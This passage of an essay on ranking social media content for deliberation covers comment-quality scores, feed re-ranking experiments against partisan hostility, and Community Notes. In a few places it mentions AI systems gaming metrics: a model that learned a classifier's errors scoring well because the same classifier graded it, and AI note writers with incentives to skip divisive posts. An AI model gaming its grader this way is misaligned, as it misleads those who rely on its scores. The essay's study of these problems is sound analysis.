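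Other projects report better results. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) adapted the index to online chat, had a model score each message three times, and found high consistency in a human check of 108 messages. Performance varies with the material and the coding scheme, so a platform would need to repeat the human check on its own comments, for each language and topic, before relying on the scores.

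### When the score becomes a target

All these studies scored text whose writers had nothing to gain from a high score. Commenters would have a reason to seek high scores if a platform used them for ranking. How they would respond must largely be inferred, but there is some evidence.

Commenters can easily produce these signals without having listened to anyone, by writing more, adding a "therefore" and politely acknowledging the other side. Jigsaw published code for a tool that gives writers feedback as they type. It was meant to help people reconsider rude comments, but it would work equally well for raising a score.

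AI tools make these signals even easier to produce. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), groups of language models held 1,320 discussions and scored an average of 2.939 on AQuA. The human benchmark, from a citizens' deliberation called Europolis, was 2.980, and the difference was not statistically significant. The AI groups' scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with 0.43 for the human benchmark. If many people used such tools to write their comments, most comments would probably score about the same, and the ranking would depend on tiny, meaningless differences. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, monologues scored at least as high as debates on justification, common good and respect, so a writer can do well on these measures without an opponent.

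The closest documented case of optimising against a text score comes from AI development. Hartmann and colleagues describe how developers used Perspective to filter or label training data, then used it again to grade the finished models. A model that had learned the classifier's errors scored well because the same classifier graded it. A writing assistant tuned to a platform's comment score would have the same problem.

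Some adaptation would be welcome, since a person who adds a real reason just to rank higher still gives readers something to assess. A writing assistant might also help people whose dialect the classifier marks down, though only by having them write in someone else's voice. The platform would lose information, because a careful tone would no longer be evidence of the writer's effort.

A minimum score would put less pressure on commenters than a score to maximise, because they would gain nothing by polishing a comment that already passes. But a speaker whom the classifier underrates would drop out of the ranking altogether instead of moving down a few places. The safest option is to use the scores only for an audit, in which people check a sample of them, and not for ranking.

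### Adding up the indicators

Even with perfect measurement, a platform would have to combine several indicators into one ranking, and the usual way is to add them. Steenbergen and colleagues added three parts of their index: justification (0 to 3), appeal to the common good (0 or 1), and respect for groups (0 to 2). The table applies that sum to three invented comments on a rent cap.

| Comment | Justification | Common good | Respect | Sum |
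|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises tenants and invokes the good of the city, but gives no reason | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gives two complete reasons, but only insults landlords | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gives one loose reason, mentions the good of the city, insults nobody | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The three comments have the same sum, so they rank equally. If the platform instead requires a score of at least 1 in every column, only the third comment qualifies, although the second has the best argument.

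Stolwijk, Oschatz and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Deliberative Standards for Online Political Communication*, object to both methods. Adding up the indicators lets a high score on one make up for a failure on another, while using a minimum lets one failure cancel every achievement. Both methods also assume that the qualities belong together, but the team gives examples where they conflict. The more opposing views a debate contains, the fewer people want to join it. Politicians are more accountable when they speak in public but more respectful behind closed doors. Demanding elaborate justification favours established positions over new ones that nobody has had time to work out. The Commons debate offers a little support, since respect for others' demands correlated negatively with every other part of the index tested, though that result is based on nine speeches.

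Their second objection is that a society can be full of good conversations without being a deliberative democracy. Arguments also have to reach the people who make binding decisions, and a civil thread changes nothing if no journalist or politician hears about it. They quote Habermas's remark about the "farfetched ideal" as a sign that he too doubts such standards are useful. This stretches the passage, in which Habermas explains where his standard comes from without abandoning it.

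They propose a "summative" approach, borrowed from the political scientists Bächtiger and Parkinson, in which deliberation emerges from many imperfect parts of a system. A platform would draw people in, get them to share what they know, and connect them with news media and politicians, without trying to make each discussion deliberative. It might tolerate incivility where that helps suppressed voices speak, and shield readers who would be put off by it. They suggest measuring exposure, engagement (likes and comments), information sharing, contact with varied news sources, users and political actors, and, where possible, fact-checks. The weights would vary by person and could change over time.

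The criticism is stronger than the remedy. A single comment need not have every virtue, which fits Habermas's view that the public sphere only has to supply competing, well-informed opinions. But Facebook and X already count likes and comments, and the audit by Milli and colleagues found more anger and hostility in the feed that Twitter's engagement ranking produced. The team considers the overlap with commercial practice an advantage because it makes the approach easier to adopt, but it also means a platform could relabel its present objective as deliberative. Metrics with personal weights are presumably still added together, so many likes could make up for a lack of fact-checks. Shielding readers from uncivil posts may also keep suppressed voices from the people who haven't heard them.

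Stolwijk and colleagues also offer no evidence that their metrics lead to better collective decisions, so their list is no better than the one they criticise at connecting single discussions to effects on society. The most useful item on their list is the link between online discussion and politics. Researchers could trace whether arguments that first appear in comment threads later turn up in news reports or parliamentary debates, and whose arguments they are. This would take months and couldn't be used to rank individual comments, but it would test the claim that online discussion influences decisions.

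## Re-ranking feeds to reduce partisan hostility

A platform can also rank posts by how it expects them to affect readers. Several American teams have tried this with affective polarisation, which is people's dislike of the other party's supporters. Their software moves down posts that seem likely to increase hostility, or adds posts that might reduce it. The researchers then survey users to see whether their feelings have changed.

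### From a survey scale to a ranking score

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) turned each of the eight antidemocratic attitudes in a survey scale into instructions for rating a post. Voelkel and colleagues had used the scale with 32,059 American partisans to compare 25 ways of changing such attitudes. Two members of Jia's team rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, and GPT-4 then rated 200 of them using the same scheme. The last column shows how closely its ratings matched theirs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

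| Attitude | Definition | Agreement between GPT-4 and the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike for supporters of the other party | 0.81 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for party gain | −0.09 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side | 0.73 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore such practices to elect one's own candidate | 0.32 |
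| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | 0.69 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | 0.61 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side | 0.69 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other side | 0.51 |

The survey asks about a person's beliefs, so the team had to decide how each attitude would appear in a post. They rated how strongly each post would promote the attitude among readers, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). For partisan animosity, a post started at 1 and gained one point for name-calling and another for emotion or exaggeration. The ranker adds the eight ratings, for a total between 8 and 24, and puts the posts with the lowest totals at the top. The prompt for GPT-4 names and defines one attitude, lists the features to look for, and asks for a rating and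 a reason.

GPT-4's totals ranked the posts in much the same order as the coders' totals, with a rank correlation of 0.75. The model did worst on support for undemocratic practices, the attitude most directly connected with democracy. The coders gave 99% of the test posts the lowest rating for it, but GPT-4 agreed with them on only 72.5%, so it must have rated more than a quarter of the posts higher than the coders did.

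The instructions may explain this. Under them, any post with name-calling or emotion gets a 2, even if it supports nothing undemocratic, and GPT-4 may have followed them more literally than the coders did. No rating fits a calm post that proposes closing polling stations in the other party's areas, because a 3 also requires name-calling and emotion.

### Tests on a mock feed

In March 2023, Jia and colleagues assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to seven groups. Six groups scrolled through 60 political posts on a mock site, which took about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. Everyone then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). The table shows how much lower partisan animosity was in each group than among people whose feed ranked posts by engagement.

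| Feed | Reduction in animosity, in degrees | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | 8.1 | < 0.001 |
| Antidemocratic posts moved to the bottom | 5.0 | 0.02 |
| Newest posts first | 4.8 | 0.02 |
| Antidemocratic posts replaced with pro-democratic ones | 4.5 | 0.04 |
| Antidemocratic posts blurred behind a warning | 3.2 | 0.10 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | 1.0 | 0.65 |

This experiment used the hand-made ratings. In June the team repeated part of it with 558 new participants, this time using GPT-4's scores. Ranking by those scores reduced animosity by 5.5 degrees compared with engagement ranking. Time spent on the feed did not differ significantly in either experiment.

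Moving antidemocratic posts down did no better than showing the newest posts first, so on this evidence a platform could get the same benefit without a language model. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as ignoring unfavourable court rulings. An exploratory analysis suggests the fall in animosity came mostly from people with weak party loyalties.

People who saw warnings were more likely than the other groups to feel that the site threatened free speech. Moving or replacing posts didn't cause this concern, but participants couldn't know what the ranker had moved or replaced. The finding therefore shows how people react to visible restrictions, not that hidden ones restrict speech less.

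### Ten days on X

The mock site showed only politics, which is usually a small part of a real feed. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested the method on participants' own X feeds during the 2024 presidential campaign and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They published the final version in *Science* in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

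Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed before it appeared on screen. A small classifier picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each one expressed each of the eight attitudes, and the system labelled a post hostile if GPT-3.5 found at least four. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed before the experiment changed it.

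The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. For the first three days, the extension did not change anyone's feed. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one treatment group and added hostile posts in another. The added posts came from the feeds of participants with the same politics. Each treatment group had its own control group with an unchanged feed.

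Moving hostile posts down reduced the number participants saw by 91% and made them 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party in a survey the day after the experiment (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding about eleven hostile posts a day made participants 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of the recent rise in American partisan hostility, but the interval comes close to zero, and they did not measure whether the effect lasted beyond a day. In short surveys inside the feed, participants also reported less anger and sadness when the extension moved hostile posts down, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey. The team found no significant change in the other seven attitudes after correcting for the number of tests.

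The 2024 version reports no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. People whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts averaged 42 minutes a day on X, compared with 47 in the control group, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). According to The Decoder's news report on the research, *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, those participants spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. An experiment of this size can't rule out a loss of a tenth of viewing time, which would matter to a platform.

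### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a wider range of rankers for much longer. In January 2024 the Center for Human-Compatible AI invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms and offered $60,000 in prizes (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2024). According to QUT's *GenAI Lab team makes the finals of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the organisers chose nine finalists from 21 entries.

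*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three contest entries and two rankers that the organisers built from Jigsaw's comment classifiers. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. The table gives each ranker's effect compared with a control group. The polarisation index combines thermometer ratings with how comfortable people are having friends in each party, and the experience index includes useful learning and upsetting content, among other things. Both indices are in standard deviations, and asterisks mark p < 0.05.

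| Ranker | What it did | Polarisation | Quality of experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as curiosity and compassion | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced some political posts with ones that defy expectations about a party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
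| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

All five rankers reduced polarisation slightly, but only two of the individual effects were statistically significant. On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This change falls short of the usual standard of significance (p < 0.1). People became slightly cooler towards their own party as well as warmer towards the other, so part of the narrowing may be disappointment with their own side. Among participants who had not used X before the changes began, the effect on the index was about half as large and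 not significant.

Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party or knowledge of the news. Even the ranker that added news didn't improve people's scores on a quiz about recent headlines. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose on X. The team concludes that platforms can't assume their current ranking strikes the best trade-off between business and social aims.

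The researchers dropped one of their classifiers, Jigsaw's score for nuance, because it mostly measured comment length. Other automatic scores of argument have the same kind of validity problem.

Guess and colleagues' study of Facebook and Instagram was one of several experiments with Meta during the 2020 election, none of which detectably changed polarisation. In different experiments, the researchers removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, removed political adverts or restored the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X also left affective polarisation unchanged. Jia and colleagues suggest that their intervention worked because it targeted particular content in a strong dose and because they measured immediate reactions. A chronological feed still contains much of the hostile content, so a null result doesn't rule out an effect from targeting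 hostility directly.

The positive results are similar in size. Levy's experiment, which asked people to subscribe to news outlets they would usually disagree with, reduced polarisation by about one degree, compared with 1.5 in the Challenge and 2.1 on X. The three experiments tested different interventions, so they aren't strict replications. Their similar results make a small real effect more likely, but they don't support expecting a large one.

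### What a thermometer reading leaves out

A thermometer rating measures how a person feels about a group, while Cohen and Fung's conditions concern opportunities, so someone's feelings may improve while their opportunities get worse. In the mock-site experiment, people who saw no feed had the lowest average animosity. A platform that tried only to minimise animosity might therefore stop showing politics, which would fail the conditions for diversity and access to information.

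Habermas's standard concerns the quality of what people contribute, but none of the three teams reports whether participants exchanged more reasons with their opponents. The closest measure is the set of empathy questions in the Challenge, one of which was about whether it is important to imagine how things look to the other party. The news quiz relates to access to information. Neither the empathy results nor the quiz results changed significantly.

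The surveys also covered only readers, while re-ranking affects writers too. The system used on X labelled 34% of political posts in Republican participants' feeds as hostile, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Piccardi and colleagues describe the intervention as bipartisan because readers in both parties reacted similarly. Cohen and Fung's expression condition depends on whether writers in both parties lost similar shares of their audience, which readers' reactions don't show.

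### Hostility as an obstacle to argument

Lower hostility may still matter as a precondition for deliberation. People who think the other party's supporters are malicious will suspect a trick instead of considering their arguments, so a feed that supplies more arguments won't help. Hostility can also drive people out of the discussion, which leaves fewer views to consider. And members of a losing minority have less reason to accept the result of a vote if they think the winners despise them. Lazar argues for toleration as a democratic aim on similar grounds.

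The evidence for this argument is mixed. Stray and colleagues cite research linking affective polarisation to political intolerance, belief in misinformation from one's own side and weaker support for democratic norms. They also acknowledge scholars who find little connection between affective polarisation and support for undemocratic practices or violence. The experiments fit the sceptics' view, because animosity fell while support for violence and undemocratic practices did not. But a one- or two-degree fall in animosity might produce further effects too small to detect. The Challenge raised general trust in other people by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which gives the argument some support.

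Like Habermas's demand for enough deliberation, this argument supports a limit, in this case on the share of hostile posts in a feed. It doesn't justify rewarding posts for making people feel ever warmer toward each other. The argument also doesn't determine where to set the limit, because nobody has shown how warm people must feel before they start to consider each other's reasons.

### Anger as part of protest

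People who protest against an injustice usually have to accuse someone of causing it, and they are often angry. One ranker in the Challenge moved posts down for expressing "moral outrage", which Jigsaw defines as anger, disgust or frustration at people who seem to violate the author's ethical standards. Much of what abolitionists wrote about slaveholders would fit that definition. A ranker that lowers such posts favours people who are content with the way things are, because they have less to be angry about.

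The rule used on X raises the same problem. Piccardi and colleagues told the model that a biased evaluation of facts may include messages that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which covers most political advocacy. They also found that partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation tend to appear together. Together, these four are enough for the system to move a post down, even if the post supports neither violence nor any undemocratic practice.

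Suppose a voter writes, "They closed our polling station again. You can't trust anyone, and I want nothing to do with the people who voted for this," and a party official politely announces that the closure will save money. Under the definitions, the model could reasonably find all four attitudes in the voter's post and might find one or none in the official's. The ranker would then move the voter's complaint down and leave the announcement where it was, although the official is making it harder to vote.

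In an interview with Northeastern University, Jia stressed that "we didn't remove anything", because removing posts might raise concerns about censorship. But the system calculated how many places to move a hostile post down by multiplying its position by its number of yeses and then by ten. A post in third place with four yeses would move down 120 places. The median participant saw only 94 posts a day, so for most readers this has nearly the same effect as removing the post.

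Defenders of these rankers can reply that hostility silences people too, and that the voter could accuse the official without rejecting everyone who voted for the party. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. A platform could also apply a narrower rule, moving posts down only if they support violence or undemocratic practices. This would protect most angry protest, but it might lose much of the benefit. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that seeing more posts that expressed partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship or biased evaluation of facts was associated with colder feelings. Angry protest is likely to express the same attitudes.

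Adding posts avoids some of this conflict. The news ranker in the Challenge reduced polarisation about as much as the ranker that demoted toxic posts, and it did so without deleting or penalising anything, although inserted posts still take up space. Its users reported worse experiences, perhaps because news is often unpleasant or because the new posts came from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. A platform that cares about protest has good reason to try adding posts, despite the worse experiences, before it demotes angry ones.

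### The cost of scoring and who can do it

Asking a language model eight questions about every post each time someone opened the app would be expensive. Piccardi and colleagues scored only political posts, put up to ten posts in each request and stored the answers for reuse. Ten political posts needed eight requests instead of 80. Storing the scores makes the cost depend on how many posts people write, not how often the platform shows them.

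Suppose users write 100 million posts a day and a third are political. If a language model answers eight questions about each political post, and each question uses 100 tokens (the word fragments by which providers usually charge), it processes roughly 27 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, that costs about $2,700 a day, which a large platform could easily afford. Jia and colleagues suggest reducing the cost further by training a smaller model on the language model's ratings.

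Speed is harder to achieve. The extension on X added a delay of about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. The Challenge required its rankers to respond within half a second, so the teams that used large models to choose new posts scored those posts in advance.

Outside researchers can re-rank feeds without a platform's consent, because a browser extension changes the feed inside the user's browser. The University of Washington's *study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the X experiment have released their code. But recruiting participants can be expensive. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment.

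Working independently of the platform also limited the experiments. The extensions worked only in desktop browsers, although most people use social media on their phones, and couldn't search all of the platform's posts. Like the earlier Facebook study, these experiments can't show how writers would respond if everyone's feed changed. Journalists and politicians might become less hostile to keep their audience, which would make the effect larger than the experiments suggest, or they might learn to express the same contempt in words the model doesn't detect.

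These experiments also partly avoid the problem of who may set a ranking objective. The researchers chose the values, but participants agreed to a changed feed and could uninstall the extension. The people whose posts moved down had no such choice, though they lost only volunteers' attention. If a platform used the same ranker for everyone, these posters could lose most of their audience.

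## Selecting what opposing groups both approve: Community Notes

Ranking posts by hostility requires someone to define hostility. A platform can avoid this by asking people on both sides of a political divide what they approve of, then choosing the items that both sides rate well. Researchers call approval from both sides "diverse approval" and ranking by it "bridging". The best-known example is Community Notes, a programme on X in which volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers' ratings determine which corrections everyone sees. Community Notes selects notes and does not rank the feed, so its record is only indirect evidence about how a bridging feed would work.

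### The lowest approval rate

Revel and colleagues give a simple version of the formula. The platform divides its users into groups and scores each item *i* by its lowest approval rate in any group *g*:

$$\text{DA}(i) = \min_{g}\ \frac{\text{people in } g \text{ who approve of } i}{\text{people in } g}$$

Suppose 50 left-wing and 50 right-wing readers see three posts about housing.

| Post | Left | Right | Everyone | Diverse approval |
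|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: calls for a rent cap | 88% | 32% | 60% | 32% |
| B: wants landlords to publish repair records | 60% | 44% | 52% | 44% |
| C: blames the left-wing mayor for high rents | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Post A has the most support overall but loses to Post B, whose lowest approval rate from any group is higher. More approval from the left would not help Post A, because only the lowest rate counts. Polis, a consultation tool used in Taiwan, multiplies the groups' approval rates instead. Post A would then win by 0.28 to 0.26, so the choice between two versions of diverse approval can change the result.

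### How Community Notes scores a note

Contributors rate each proposed note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X records these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0. The result is a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most of it is empty, because a typical rater scores fewer than 1% of the notes. The algorithm then looks for a few numbers per rater and per note that best reproduce the ratings it has. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write the predicted rating of note *j* by rater *i* as

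$$\hat{r}_{ij} = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + \gamma_i\,\delta_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean. The rater intercept $\alpha_i$ is higher for people who rate everything generously. The rater factor $\gamma_i$ and the note factor $\delta_j$ are positions on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The algorithm infers the scale from which people tend to like the same notes, without any labels for who is left-wing or right-wing.

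The note intercept $\beta_j$ is the approval that remains after accounting for raters' generosity and viewpoint. The overall mean plus $\beta_j$ is the predicted rating from a rater of average generosity whose viewpoint is in the middle of the scale.

Suppose ten equally generous people rate two notes. Eight have a factor of +1, two have a factor of −1, and the overall mean is 0.4.

| | Helpful ratings from the eight | Helpful ratings from the two | Share helpful | Note factor | Note intercept |
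|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 8 | 0 | 80% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Note Q | 6 | 2 | 80% | −0.125 | 0.475 |

A majority vote would treat the notes alike. The model attributes most of Note P's support to viewpoint and gives it a low intercept. X shows a note once its intercept passes a threshold, so with a threshold of 0.4 only Note Q would appear. In this example the intercept depends on the midpoint between the two sides' approval rates rather than on the lower rate, so a note that 100% of one side and 60% of the other found helpful would score the same as one that 80% of each side found helpful.

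The algorithm also penalises large values, which pulls scores based on few ratings towards zero. With other values held fixed, it estimates the intercept by subtracting the other terms from each rating, adding up the remainders, and dividing by the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant is 1, Note Q's intercept falls to 0.43, and with five ratings divided in the same proportions it would be just under 0.4. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the programme. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes a separate filter that X uses to hold back notes whose early support comes mostly from one side, even if most raters liked them.

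X publishes its code and ratings, so outsiders can check this description. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) fitted the model themselves in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. When they compared notes that X had rated helpful with notes it had not, the helpful note had the higher intercept in about 92% of comparisons.

### How many notes appear, and what they do

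Most notes never reach the public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, of the notes up to March 2025 that called a post misleading, 12% were judged helpful, 3% were judged unhelpful and 85% got no verdict. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* reports that 10.9% of proposed notes are visible. A shortage of raters explains part of this. In June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. The rest had enough ratings but not enough agreement.

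Notes also arrive late. In early 2025 the median successful note gained helpful status 4 hours 47 minutes after it was submitted and 15 hours 17 minutes after the original post. Fortune (2025) reports a mean of 14 days, down from more than 100 in 2022, but a few very slow notes can raise the mean without affecting the median. Delays matter most in emergencies. ISD, which researches disinformation, sampled popular false claims about two hurricanes in 2024 and found that 10% had received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours.

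Once a note appears, people share the post less. Miller and colleagues cite a study by Slaughter and colleagues that found a 46% drop in reposts after a note was attached. They also cite Chuai and colleagues, who estimated that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly double the odds that the author deletes the post. The later a note appears, the less it reduces total reposts. If a post already has half the reposts it would get without a note, cutting the rest by 46% lowers the total by only 23%.

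The notes also seem to be accurate. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines to be entirely accurate. But this is only one topic, with plentiful published evidence, and the figure doesn't account for false posts that never got a note.

### AI writers and Meta's version

X opened the programme to AI writers in September 2025 but left the ratings to people. The R Street Institute found that over the next seven months, 18.0% of AI-written notes were shown, compared with 8.9% of human-written notes. Both kinds of note took a median of about six hours to get a verdict. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. By September the number of notes shown each day had risen by 86%.

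X's own team runs the largest AI writer, which produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026. This complicates one of the main attractions of diverse approval, that the platform doesn't have to judge content. Raters still decide which notes appear, and volunteers can write a note on any post. But on 42% of the posts with a visible note, AI had written all the proposed notes, so raters could only choose among those.

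The same AI writer also uses diverse approval as a training signal. X trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful, and another to predict whether a draft will succeed. A third model monitors incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. X also limits how many notes each AI writer can write per day based on its success rate, which is the number of its notes judged helpful minus the number judged unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

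These rules save volunteers' time, since the writer used only 22% of all ratings to produce over half the visible notes. They also give AI writers an incentive to avoid posts that will divide raters, however misleading those posts are. Miller and colleagues don't report whether AI writers avoid such posts.

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would replace professional fact-checkers in the United States with a similar programme. According to Meta's page *Community Notes*, people who have disagreed in past ratings must agree that a note is helpful. In September 2026 Meta began tests in 16 Latin American countries, where it may also move away from fact-checkers. So far, notes seem to cover few false posts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on just 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking site had debunked. Mantzarlis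 (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reports that notes did appear on politicians' posts during the 2026 midterms, but not all of the notes checked facts.

### Corrections that one side rejects

A rule that requires agreement from both sides gives each side a near-veto. This protects minorities, because under a majority vote the eight like-minded raters of Note P could attach notes to their opponents' posts whenever they liked. The rule also blocks accurate notes that one side doesn't want to see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks.

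| Election | Election notes that gained helpful status | All notes |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By contrast, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation succeeded, presumably because neither party defends scammers. At most 3% of Elon Musk's annotated posts had a successful note, as did fewer than 0.1% of those by Kamala Harris's campaign.

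Election notes might also fail because people write them badly. The R Street figures offer some support for this, since 15.8% of AI-written political notes were shown, compared with 5.7% of those written by people. Better sources and calmer wording may win over some opponents. But AI writers may also have picked easier posts, and good writing isn't always enough. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes the claim that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the claim. People and AI writers proposed notes on it, but none passed.

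This is a serious gap under Cohen and Fung's condition of access to reliable information, because voters most need corrections on subjects that divide them. Lowering the threshold would make notes appear more often, but it could also reduce confidence in the programme, which ISD suggests people trust partly because it stays out of bitter disputes. Professional fact-checkers could cover the disputed cases, but one side may distrust them for the same reason it rejects the notes.

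### Which division counts

The result also depends on how the platform divides people. Half of the 100 readers in the housing example might be tenants and half owners, with some of each in both parties. Their approvals could then be as follows, with the totals unchanged.

| Post | Tenants | Owners | Diverse approval by housing | Diverse approval by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rent cap | 88% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
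| B: repair records | 90% | 14% | 14% | 44% |
| C: blames the mayor | 42% | 58% | 42% | 20% |

Post B ranked first when the groups were parties, and now it ranks last. An attack on the mayor ranks first because right-wing tenants and right-wing owners both enjoy it. Neither grouping is wrong, but a platform that groups users by party will treat a conflict between landlords and tenants as common ground whenever the conflict cuts across party lines.

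Community Notes infers its scale, so no engineer has to choose the groups. In all 13 countries that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, the scale matched the main political division among X users. In the United States, about 95% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and about 95% of those on Democrats' posts fell on the other. This is reassuring if the main division is the one that matters. But the scale has one dimension and reflects what volunteers choose to rate, so smaller conflicts have little influence on it. A minority whose views fit neither camp can't rely on this kind of veto.

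Ovadya and Thorburn list as an open problem of bridging how a platform can distinguish deep political divisions from harmless ones, such as the one between librarians and people who like fishing. Making this distinction involves a judgment about which conflicts matter to society, even if the platform never analyzes the content of posts.

### Coordinated raters

People can also organise to change a note's status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. It gained helpful status about three hours after someone proposed it. The account that made the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing doesn't prove the subscribers caused the change, but the magazine found at least twenty more such appeals by that Telegram channel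 and one other.

The model discounts partisan ratings only if it can identify the partisans. It places people with few ratings near the middle of the scale, so it treats them as neutral. Suppose a note has a factor of 0.3 and the overall mean is 0.4. If an established opponent with a factor of −1 rates the note unhelpful, the rating subtracts only 0.1 from the sum behind the note's intercept, because the model already predicted a rating nearly that low. The same rating from a newcomer subtracts 0.4. A group of new raters who hide their politics can therefore lower the note's intercept more than the same number of known opponents.

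Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings, once the effect of viewpoint is removed, closely match the note quality estimated from everyone's ratings. They tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. On heavily rated notes, the method needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the existing model's accuracy, and simulated attacks changed its scores much less. The test had no independent record of which notes were good. The method could also reduce the influence of someone who knows more than the other raters and often disagrees with them, as it does for saboteurs.

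### From notes to posts

Several systems have applied bridging to comments and posts. Before Australia's 2013 election, the site YourView gave commenters a credibility score that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. Revel and colleagues report that Facebook has used diverse approval to rank comments, and documents leaked by Frances Haugen mention experiments with signs of positive conversation between different kinds of people. X has tested highlighting posts that people liked across political divides, according to Columbia Journalism Review. None of these accounts includes results showing whether discussion improved.

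The best evidence from a feed comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where the Diverse Approval ranker had no significant effect on polarisation. But the ranker relied on a language model's predictions of approval, so real ratings could still have a larger effect.

Approval also means something different for posts than for notes. Raters judge whether a note adds accurate context, so someone can find a correction helpful even if it embarrasses their own party. Liking a post usually means agreeing with at least part of it. The right-wing readers in the example may understand the case for a rent cap and still not like Post A. A feed ranked only by diverse approval would keep moving such posts down, even though Habermas expects public argument to produce disagreement rather than consensus.

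Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to help people understand and respect one another across divisions, so that conflict becomes more constructive, and that it does not mean "making everyone believe the same things". They also think unexpected approval can make people reconsider, because people take a point more seriously when someone on their own side accepts it. Because the method uses patterns of reaction instead of the meaning of the text, a platform can apply it in many languages, although its validity may vary between cultures.

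This answers the charge that bridging aims at consensus, but diverse approval is only a proxy for the understanding they want. They acknowledge that evidence for its validity is limited, that it may reward shallow content such as cat memes, and that people could learn to write "bridging-bait". They also ask when bridging is appropriate. These doubts are reasons to give diverse approval only a modest weight in the ranking score, so that Post B gets some help without Post A disappearing. Their paper also sketches a different signal, in which people label exchanges between opponents as positive or not and a model learns to predict the labels. Post A could do well by that measure if landlords answered it seriously. But the platform would again need someone to define a good exchange, which is unnecessary with diverse approval.

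## Guaranteeing each group of readers a place among top comments

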